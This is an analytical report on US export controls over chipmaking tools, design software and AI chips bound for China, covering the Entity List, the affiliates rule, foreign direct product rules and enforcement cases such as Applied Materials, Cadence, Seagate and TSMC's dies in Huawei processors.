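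The committee argued that toolmakers can afford to lose Chinese sales because the world will still need the chips. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said much the same. These comments weaken the case that a wider ban would ruin the industry, but both men had reason to reassure investors. Orders from fabs in other countries might also take years to replace lost Chinese orders.

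The bigger disagreement is over whether a wider ban would help Chinese toolmakers catch up. Their share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. The committee says Beijing is already giving them about as much money as they can use, so a ban would not speed them up much. But they also need customers willing to test unfinished machines on real production lines. Chinese fabs have little reason to take that risk while they can buy from Lam, but they would have to if they were cut off. A wider ban would probably reduce China's production a lot in the near term and give its toolmakers more practice, so its value depends on how long they would need to catch up.

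China may already be making progress in lithography. The committee wrote in 2025 that no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable DUV machine, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype. China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (July 2026) described a report that a Chinese company had started producing immersion machines. These machines may not be accurate and reliable enough for a busy fab. If they are, foreign immersion machines will be a much weaker chokepoint. The committee's proposal to restrict older DUV machines throughout China, which supporters in Congress have taken up in a bill called the MATCH Act, would then have less time to work.

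### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In spring 2020, its trade staff began discussing a "dual-build" process, in which workers in Gloucester would partly assemble the machines and a subsidiary in South Korea would finish them. The company was preparing for possible limits on sales to SMIC and other Chinese customers.

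On September 25, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a license to send SMIC certain items, including ion implanters. The next day, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials asked BIS for licenses to ship machines to SMIC directly from Gloucester, while sending others through Korea without licenses.

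Applied Materials made 54 such shipments from March 2021 to June 2022, and BIS charged it with two further attempts. The equipment was worth about $126 million. None of it was on the list of machines that need a license throughout China, so the violation was due to who the buyer was. The company also sent SMIC enclosures and wafer-handling units from Singapore for the same machines. Those shipments were legal because the company had made the parts in Asia and they did not fall under American jurisdiction.

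The main question in the case was whether final assembly abroad had made the equipment Korean. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty* explains that BIS refused to decide this by "substantial transformation", a test of whether work in another country has turned a product into something new. The ruling matters to any toolmaker that ships half-built machines to a foreign plant.

Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay a $252 million penalty, twice the value of the equipment involved and the most the law allowed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company must also audit its compliance program, and BIS can ban it from exporting if it breaks the settlement within three years. The fine alone is a limited deterrent. If a company keeps half the price of a sale as gross profit,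 a fine of twice the price outweighs that profit on average only if the chance of getting caught is above one in four. An export ban is a much more serious threat to a company that sells most of its machines abroad.

### Chip design software

A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for engineers to place by hand. Instead, they write code describing what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into a detailed layout. The software also simulates the chip, checks whether signals will arrive on time and flags features the foundry cannot make. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, whose EDA business is largely American, sell most of the world's advanced design tools.

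The United States began with a narrow control in August 2022, when BIS restricted software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. Chipmakers were starting to use this design for their most advanced processes, at about 3 nanometers and below. Chinese foundries could not make such chips, so the rule had little effect on their production at the time. It was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from preparing for the next generation.

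In its December 2024 rule, BIS clarified that suppliers need a license for any design software subject to the EAR if they know a customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China. They need no license under this provision if a foundry in Taiwan will make the chip, though the foundry must do its own checks.

BIS also clarified the rules for software keys, the codes that unlock a program for a paying customer. A key needs the same export license as the program it unlocks. If a customer is added to the Entity List after buying the software, the supplier needs a license to renew the customer's access. This gives the US government some control over software that a Chinese company already has, control it lacks over machines already in Chinese fabs. The restriction works only if the customer can't bypass the key or use a copied version of the program.

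In May 2025, BIS imposed a much broader control, sending letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that required licenses for design software going to China, even for customers designing ordinary chips. BIS withdrew the letters in early July as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and the companies restored access. The restriction lasted about six weeks, which was too short to stop many chip projects, but it gave Chinese designers a strong reason to try domestic software.

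Cadence also faced charges over earlier sales. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied design tools to CSCC, a customer with ties to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) counts at least 59 exports before Cadence ended the relationship in September 2020 because of those ties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) links the buyers to the development of military supercomputers.

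On July 28, 2025, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It will pay more than $140.6 million to settle the criminal and civil cases. Rules in force well before the 2022 chip controls required a license for the sales because of who the customer was, regardless of how advanced the software was.

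## Restricting named companies through the Entity List

The Applied Materials and Cadence cases both involved the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started in February 1997 to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. BIS later widened the grounds for adding companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon.

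### How a company gets on the list, and off it

To add an organization to the Entity List, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The government doesn't have to show that the organization broke a law or has already acted against those interests.

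The End-User Review Committee, made up of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, decides which companies go on the Entity List. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a company, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the two higher boards that settle license disputes, and then to the President.

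Under the voting rules, Commerce could not have kept Megaspeed off the list alone, because the other three departments could have outvoted it. But the 30 days begin only when the committee's chair, a Commerce official, circulates the proposal, and BIS drafts the rule that carries out the decision. Bessent may have meant this when he said Commerce had "the pen".

BIS announces additions in the Federal Register, usually with immediate effect, though goods already on their way tend to get a short grace period. The published reasons can give very little detail. In April 2024, BIS added four Chinese companies for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items for China's military modernization. The South China Morning Post reported that the case was about AI chips, which was revealed only in a BIS official's Senate testimony that day.

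Each entry specifies which items need a license and how officials will review applications. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods not on the control list, and most set a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whenever the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, even if it never takes possession of the goods, according to Hughes Hubbard. Few license exceptions are available. The Entity List restricts only exports, so it does not freeze a company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products.

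A listed company can ask in writing for removal or better terms, but all the committee's members must agree. If one department objects, another can take the dispute to a higher board, but the company has no further appeal within BIS. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 143 additions from March to October 2025. BIS announced removals only once between then and June 2026.

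### SMIC's lenient terms

BIS added SMIC and ten affiliates in December 2020, citing evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military industry (Federal Register (2020)). The presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below. The rule did not list those items, so machines that could also make older chips could be excluded from the presumption.

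Most sales could therefore continue with a license. According to the House committee's report, BIS approved 83 percent of the license applications it decided from one toolmaker. By 2023 SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips, which the 2020 terms were supposed to prevent.

BIS tightened the terms of SMIC's main entry in December 2024. License applications under that entry now face a presumption of denial unless the items are for making 200-millimeter wafers, an older and smaller size, in a factory built for them.

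### The chip and AI companies on the list

In February 2015 BIS listed the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, along with the National University of Defense Technology. It said they had used American parts to build the Tianhe supercomputers, which it believed China was using for work on nuclear explosives. In April 2021 it added four more centers and three Chinese processor designers because they had built supercomputers that the military used.

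BIS added the next large group, 36 entities in China and Japan, in December 2022. The group included the memory maker YMTC and the AI chip designer Cambricon. BIS said that most had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernization, and that many were major AI chip businesses with close government ties, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS listed YMTC because of the risk that the company would pass American technology to Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision.

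In October 2023 BIS added Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese AI chip designers, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List. It said their chips could provide AI for advanced weapons and surveillance. A footnote to their entries extended the license requirement to chips that foreign foundries made for them.

The December 2024 additions mostly targeted the companies that supply Chinese chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives these reasons:

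| Entities added | Examples | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Toolmakers Naura and Piotech, design software firm Empyrean | Helping to develop or produce chips for military use |
| 10 | SwaySure, SiCarrier | Significant risk of helping Huawei's effort to produce advanced-node chips in China |
| 7 | Dongfang Jingyuan | Developing lithography technology with fabs that make military chips |
| 4 | AccoTest, Beijing Huafeng | Risk of diverting American items to listed companies |
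| 3 | Wise Road Capital, JAC Capital, Wingtech | Helping Beijing buy foreign chip companies and move them to China |
| 3 | Zhangjiang Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Microelectronics | Work on advanced-node chips and chips for military use |
| 2 | SMIC Advanced Technology R&D | Seeking American tools that could support advanced-node production at listed companies |
| 1 | Wuhan Xinxin | Significant risk of becoming involved in advanced-node chips |

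In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, which develops large language models, and several of its subsidiaries, saying they advanced China's military modernization through AI research. Two months later it added 82 entities, 53 of them in China. Twelve were involved in AI and supercomputing tied to China's military, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, and six of those were subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur.

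BIS's stated reasons for listing companies have become broader. In 2015 it cited particular computers and a particular weapons use. Its case against Zhipu would fit almost any successful Chinese AI lab, since the armed forces could benefit from the research of any of them. The loose legal standard allows this. Being on the Entity List has not cut Moore Threads, Biren and Zhipu off from investors. All three went public in Shanghai or Hong Kong between December 2025 and January 2026.

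BIS then added no names to the list from October 2025 to late June 2026, a pause that followed the trade truce with China. Koren and Spicher (2026) calculated in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that BIS had added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024.

On November 23, 2026, ten days after Bessent's complaint, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not say they had done so. The remote access rule had already imposed a license requirement on AI chips going to such companies in all three countries. The listing added a presumption of denial and also covered other American goods. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed,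 but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, saw a possible gap, because an ordinary Entity List entry covers only items subject to the EAR, and some less powerful chips made abroad are not.

### New names and unlisted subsidiaries

BIS has traditionally applied each entry only to the listed organization and parts of it that are not "legally distinct". The license requirement covers a listed company's branch offices, even those that trade under another name, but it covers subsidiaries with their own legal identity only if BIS lists them separately.

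BIS listed Inspur's parent group in March 2023 but took two more years to list six subsidiaries. In the meantime, the parent's entry did not stop them from buying American goods. BIS also did not list SMIC's advanced research company in Shanghai until December 2024, four years after SMIC itself. BIS can try to list a whole corporate family at once, but this makes the list long and does not cover affiliates created later. Of the 140 entries added in December 2024, eleven were for Skyverse, which makes chip inspection equipment, and its affiliates.

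Companies can also change their names. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco later took on seemingly unrelated names, and BIS had to amend its entry in 2022 and 2024. According to BIS, Cadence's customer CSCC was an alias of the listed military university. An exporter that only checks customers' names against the list will miss such cases.

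### The 50 percent rule

On September 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the "legally distinct" standard with an ownership test, known as the affiliates rule. The rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together. If the owners' entries have different terms, the strictest apply.

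BIS gave an example with four companies:

| Company | Owned by | On the list? | License terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | Yes | All items subject to the EAR, presumption of denial |
| B | | Yes | Items on the control list, case-by-case review |
| C | A (35%) and B (15%) | No | Same as A |
| D | C (50%) | No | Same as C |

A and B together own exactly half of C, so C becomes a restricted company. A's terms apply to C, and would apply even if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35 percent. D is also restricted because C owns half of it, although A and B indirectly own only 25 percent of D. If B sold a 1 percent stake in C, A and B's combined share would fall to 49 percent, and the rule would no longer automatically restrict C or D.

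In that case, exporters would still have to be careful about C. BIS treats a significant minority stake, or shared board members, as a warning sign that calls for further checks. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much, it must find out, get a license or qualify for an exception. The committee can exempt an affiliate that poses no significant risk of diversion.

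BIS argued that the old standard gave listed companies a reason to create new ones, and that its staff spent too much time tracking down the new companies. The rule would cover a new subsidiary as soon as it existed. BIS borrowed the threshold from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which has long used it for financial sanctions, so many exporters already had procedures and data for checking ownership.

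The compliance objections are serious, and BIS conceded some of them. The government's screening list would no longer include every restricted company, and reliable ownership records are hard to get for many private firms. Exporters would still be strictly liable, so BIS could penalize one for an honest mistake. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* called the duty to investigate "eye-popping". Koren and Spicher give an estimate of 20,000 newly restricted companies in China alone, about six times as many as the whole list had named. Yet BIS expected the rule to bring only about 245 more license applications a year, perhaps because it thought exporters would mostly stop selling to these companies rather than apply.

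These objections are stronger for a distributor with thousands of small customers than for a seller of AI servers, whose orders are large enough to justify a proper ownership search. For AI chips, a bigger limitation is that the test covers only ownership. A smuggler can use a company that belongs on paper to a friend or employee, and a listed company can keep its stake at 49 percent. BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold, but a lower one would not catch front companies either, and the committee would still have to list them by name.

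The 50 percent rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of the trade truce that followed Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea. The "legally distinct" standard then returned. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, advised companies to fill gaps in their ownership data during the suspension, because the rule would return automatically after a year. BIS instead extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, and the rule will return then unless BIS acts again. On the day BIS granted the extension, China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

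## Reaching foreign-made goods and Americans working abroad

The control list and the Entity List affect only items that are subject to the EAR. When a Taiwanese foundry uses a Dutch machine to make a chip for a Chinese customer, the deal may involve no American company. The United States can still claim authority over the sale if the product contains enough American parts, if it was made with American technology or equipment, or if an American is helping with the work.

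### American parts and the de minimis rule

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most countries, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed ones, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

US share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100

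Only content that would itself need a license for the destination counts as controlled. Exporters must use fair market values, and BIS does not let them reduce those values for depreciation.

Suppose a Korean company sells a Chinese factory a $10 million inspection machine containing $2.6 million of controlled American parts. The share is 26 percent, so the whole machine is subject to the EAR. If the company replaces $100,000 of those parts with Korean ones, the share falls to 25 percent and the de minimis rule no longer makes the machine subject to the EAR.

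For some products, BIS has lowered the limit to zero, so any controlled American content brings them under US export controls. It applied the zero limit to ASML's older immersion machines bound for Chinese factories that make advanced logic chips. The limit applies only if the exporting country has no export controls of its own on the machine. Japan already had such controls, and the Netherlands added them for these older machines in September 2024, so the zero limit does not apply to these machines when they are exported from either country.

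The de minimis rule is little help with the Taiwanese chip, because a bare chip usually contains no American parts.

### American technology and the foreign direct product rules

A foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. BIS has issued about a dozen versions, and in each one an item must pass two tests:

- **Product:** The item is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is. Most versions also limit the kinds of item covered.
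- **Destination or recipient:** The item is going to a particular country, company or use. In many versions this depends on what the seller knows.

Most of the rules' reach comes from the part about factory equipment. BIS counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single American etcher or tester can make every chip that passes through it subject to the rules. A machine built in another country also counts if its maker relied on the listed American technology. BIS wrote in the Federal Register in December 2024 that American tools are so common in chip factories that companies can presume any chip was made with at least one.

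An item that passes both tests is subject to the EAR, but the seller must still check whether it needs a license for the particular buyer. BIS can also tell a company by letter that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR.

### Huawei, May and August 2020

Before 2020, the main version of the rule covered only items that were themselves controlled for national security and were going to certain countries. Most phone chips were not controlled for that reason, so TSMC could keep supplying Huawei.

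In May 2020 BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone. It covered chips that foreign factories made with American equipment to designs by Huawei or its listed affiliates. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei but could ship chips already in production until mid-September.

The May rule still let Huawei buy chips that other companies had designed. For example, it could have replaced its own phone processors with standard ones from MediaTek of Taiwan, even though the same foundry would have made them with the same American tools. In August BIS dropped the condition about who designed the chip. The rule now applies when the seller knows that an item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that a listed Huawei company is a party to the sale. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

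The August version is very broad, because BIS confirmed that it covers any foreign-produced "item" made with the specified equipment, not just chips. Lawyers call it the footnote 1 rule because BIS marks the Huawei companies with footnote 1 on the Entity List.

### AI chips and supercomputers, 2022

On February 24, 2022, within a day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS announced two versions of the foreign direct product rule for Russia and Belarus. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* counts these as the fifth and sixth versions. The two versions showed that BIS could use the rule against a whole country.

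In October 2022 BIS added three versions of the foreign direct product rule aimed at China. The advanced computing rule covers AI chips and the computers that contain them. Without it, the new chip controls would have left a large gap, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and they need never enter the United States. The supercomputer rule covers almost any item made with the specified technology or tools, if the seller knows it will be used in a supercomputer in China. The third applied the Huawei approach to 28 organizations that were already on the Entity List, marking their entries with footnote 4.

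The advanced computing rule has expanded the most since then. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* shows that by November 2024 it covered chips bound for China and several dozen other countries, or for a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended it worldwide and made certain AI models subject to the EAR if a foreign developer had produced them in a data center with controlled chips, wherever the data center was.

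When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure how much of it still applied. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule removed the entry for AI models but kept the worldwide scope for chips. BIS needed that scope for its newer controls. Under the 2024 wording, a Taiwanese-made chip bound for a Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia would not have been subject to the EAR, so BIS could not have required a license for it, even if the data center mostly served Chinese customers.

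### Chipmaking machines, December 2024

By 2024 BIS had found that Chinese factories were still buying foreign machines that relied on American technology or on chips made with American tools. It responded with two more versions of the foreign direct product rule.

The equipment rule covers listed advanced machines going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The footnote 5 rule covers a wider range of machines and parts, but only for companies that BIS marks with that footnote. BIS first applied the footnote to nine new entries and seven existing ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

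Both rules also apply to a machine that contains a chip made with American tools. BIS presumes that every chip is made with American tools, so an etcher built in Malaysia could be subject to the EAR because of an ordinary controller chip inside it. At the same time, BIS removed the de minimis limit for machines containing American chips, so that a machine with an American chip would not be easier to exempt than one with a Taiwanese chip.

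| Version | Foreign-made products covered | Destination or recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (footnote 1), 2020 | Any item | Listed Huawei companies |
| Advanced computing, 2022 | AI chips and computers containing them | China at first, worldwide since 2025 |
| Supercomputer, 2022 | Any item | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Footnote 4, 2022 | Any item | 28 listed organizations at first |
| Equipment, 2024 | Listed advanced machines | China, Macau and other embargoed countries |
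| Footnote 5, 2024 | Many other chipmaking machines and parts | 16 Entity List entries at first |

Exporters in the 33 exempt countries generally need no license under either version. CustomsMobile's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* lists Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and 29 European countries. BIS reasoned that these governments could themselves control the machines. Under the equipment rule, an unlisted country, such as Taiwan, can also gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

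The exemption depends on both who sells a machine and where it ships from. Under the original footnote 5 rule, a Dutch company shipping from a warehouse in Malaysia still needed a license for one category of machine, while a Malaysian company needed one for nearly everything the rule covered. Chinese-owned companies in exempt countries got less relief than other companies there.

BIS later extended the footnote 5 rule beyond named companies. By August 2026 it also covered equipment going to any factory in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, so it now matters less whether BIS has listed a company such as CXMT.

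### One Taiwanese chip, yes or no

Suppose a startup in Shanghai designs a data center chip with a TPP of 5,000 and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The startup is not on the Entity List. The foundry makes the chip with a Dutch lithography machine and an American etching machine, and plans to ship it to China.

The chip contains no American parts, so the de minimis rule does not apply. It meets the product test of the advanced computing rule because the etcher is essential equipment based on American technology and a TPP of 5,000 puts the chip in 3A090. It also meets the destination test, because the rule applies worldwide. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR. As a 3A090 data center chip, it needs a license for China, which BIS would normally refuse.

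The foundry would need a license as long as it used that one etcher, even if every other tool in the factory were Dutch or Japanese.

Now suppose the startup orders a simple chip for washing machines, made with an old process in the same factory. The chip is not in 3A090, so the advanced computing rule does not cover it. No other version applies to an unlisted appliance supplier, so the controls do not reach the chip. If Huawei orders the same chip, they do, because the footnote 1 rule covers any item.

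### Seagate's hard drives

In April 2023 Seagate, an American company that makes most of its hard drives in Asia, agreed to pay BIS $300 million, the largest penalty under the Huawei rule. It had sold Huawei more than 7 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021. Its two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule took effect in August 2020, and Seagate became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives.

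Seagate had decided that the rule did not apply after looking only at the last stage of production. BIS said the company should have considered the whole process, which included American equipment for inspecting and testing the drives. Under that reading, one machine near the start of a long production line can make the finished product subject to the EAR.

BIS said the penalty was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the sales. But it was about 27 percent of the value of those sales, while Applied Materials later paid twice the value of its shipments. Both companies are American, and the US government can easily reach their assets and managers. BIS has also penalized foreign companies, though usually for much smaller sums. In January 2026 it fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate admitted causing the illegal transfer of about $2.8 million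 worth of goods subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Americans who help Chinese factories

A machine can fall outside both the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rules, for instance if a Chinese company builds it without American technology. Since October 2022, an American may still need a license to help deliver or service such a machine.

The rule applies to "US persons". ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* lists citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The term also covers American companies, their foreign branches and anyone physically in the United States, but not a foreign engineer working in Shanghai.

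ECRA lets BIS control Americans' activities abroad only for a short list of purposes, mostly related to weapons. BIS therefore presented the rule as a notice informing all Americans that working on advanced Chinese chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction.

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* sets out the acts that need a license: authorizing a shipment, delivering the goods, and installing, maintaining or repairing them. The restrictions apply to goods that are *not* subject to the EAR, in three situations:

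- Any item for making chips, if it is going to a Chinese company's factory that makes advanced-node chips.
- Chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology for a Chinese company's factory, if the American does not know whether the factory makes advanced-node chips.
- Equipment of the most advanced listed kinds going to China, whoever the user is. For this group, servicing needs a license only at an advanced-node factory.

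An American executive at a Chinese chipmaker needs a license to authorize delivery of a Chinese-built etcher to an advanced factory. An American accountant at the same company can process the invoice without one, because the rule excludes clerical work. It also excludes packaging and testing that do not make a chip more advanced. No license exceptions are available, and most applications involving China face a presumption of denial.

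Companies reacted immediately to the first version. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers until it had worked out what the rule meant. According to news reports, Lam and KLA withdrew staff from YMTC, and YMTC asked Americans in important technical jobs to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many left.

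In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans from the license requirement if they work for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns most of the business. Mondaq quotes BIS as saying it wanted to avoid "unduly undermining" Americans' ability to work for such companies. An American engineer at ASML, for example, no longer needs a license under this rule to repair a machine in China. The exemption covers only individuals, so an American toolmaker still needs a license for its own actions.

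The rule now most affects Americans who work for Chinese companies. They can escape it by giving up their citizenship, and at least one prominent executive appears to have done so. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, listed its founder Gerald Yin as a Chinese citizen in its 2024 annual report, after earlier reports listed him as American. The rule probably disrupted Chinese companies more in its first few months than it does now, though it still discourages American engineers from taking jobs with them.

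### Objections from international law

Governments generally accept that a country can regulate its own citizens abroad, so the rule on US persons has a fairly firm legal basis. The foreign direct product rules are harder to defend because the seller, the buyer and the factory can all be foreign.

European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology to a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law gave no basis for using them to claim authority over foreign companies. A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its equipment despite the ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

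Defenders of the rules have two main replies. The first is that countries may act against serious security threats that originate abroad. This principle is accepted, but governments disagree about how far it extends, and supplying a chip for commercial AI is very different from the traditional examples, such as counterfeiting a country's money. The second is that foreign manufacturers chose to buy American tools knowing that export rules came with them. This is more convincing for machines bought after 2020 than for older ones, whose buyers could hardly have expected the Huawei rule.

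TSMC complied with the rules in 2020 because it could not run its factories without American machines and support. The rules work as long as foreign companies need American suppliers more than they need Chinese customers, whatever a court might decide about the law.

### Objections from allies

Allied governments object that Washington is making decisions that are theirs to make. The 33-country exemption was a concession to this view, but it weakened the controls. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that SMIC and Huawei are still acquiring older immersion machines and using them to make AI chips. Those machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries whose cooperation Washington most wanted to keep.

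BIS could remove the exemption, and the machines would probably meet the product test. But the Dutch government might then order ASML to ignore the American rule, a step it did not have to take in 1982. It could also stop sharing information about what ASML sells. An agreement with the Dutch government covers parts and repairs from Dutch warehouses much more reliably than an American rule that Dutch officials resent. The exemption therefore seems sensible as long as talks about the older machines are making progress.

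China has begun to make similar claims. It answered the December 2024 rules by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Holland & Knight report, and said that companies in other countries could not pass Chinese supplies on to American buyers. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign products would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China suspended that rule within weeks as part of its trade truce with the United States. The United States can hardly object to the principle, and China's version would reach many more products.

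### Designing out American parts

Companies warn that these rules give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American suppliers. Satellite export controls are a precedent. After the United States tightened them in 1999, a European manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, developed communications satellites that it marketed as free of restricted American parts, and it sold some of them to China.

The de minimis rule is easy to avoid in this way, as the Korean inspection machine shows. The foreign direct product rules are much harder, because changing the parts in a product does not help if American tools made it. A foundry would have to replace every American machine on its production line and would lose the years of work it spent getting them to produce good chips. To avoid the December 2024 equipment rules, a toolmaker would have to get even its simplest controller chips from a factory with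 no American tools.

That makes the foreign direct product rules strong now, but it also gives companies a reason to try to build whole factories without American equipment. Chinese chipmakers were already trying to do so. Korean and Taiwanese companies have less reason to, since they also sell to American customers and would gain only the freedom to serve restricted Chinese ones. The greater danger is probably that buyers will choose Japanese tools over American ones for new factories and new kinds of machine, where they have not yet committed to a supplier and can do so at little extra cost.

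## Finding the real customer: foundry checks and smuggled chips

The rules on foreign-made chips can stop a sale only if the seller knows who the buyer is and what the chip can do. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, but Huawei later built AI processors from silicon that TSMC had made for another Chinese company. Nvidia servers have also reached China through firms in Southeast Asia that claimed to be buying them for their own use.

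### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die (the piece of silicon inside a chip's package) made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC told the Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the die in the Ascend. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

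Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for up to 1.45 million processors, before packaging losses. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a rate at which the dies would last for years.

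Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS's fines on all companies from the start of 2025 to mid-July 2026 totaled about $970 million, so it had not imposed a penalty that large in that period. TSMC could argue that Sophgo had deceived it, but this would be only a partial defense. Deception matters under the Huawei rule, which depends on what the seller knows, but a data center chip in 3A090.a needs a license for China no matter who orders it.

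### The January 2025 foundry rule

In 2023, BIS told foundries to look more closely at orders for chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS (2025) concluded that this warning sign was not enough. A chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090, and a customer could have another company combine several dies into a more powerful package. Some contracts also kept foundries from examining a customer's design files, and even with the files, it could be hard to judge a chip's speed.

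The January 2025 rule therefore starts from a presumption. It applies to advanced-node logic chips. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship one, BIS presumes that it is a data center chip in 3A090.a, which then needed a license for any destination in the world. The company can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list, which began with more than 30 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, or it counts as "authorized". An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agrees to let the foundry report on it to BIS.
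- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

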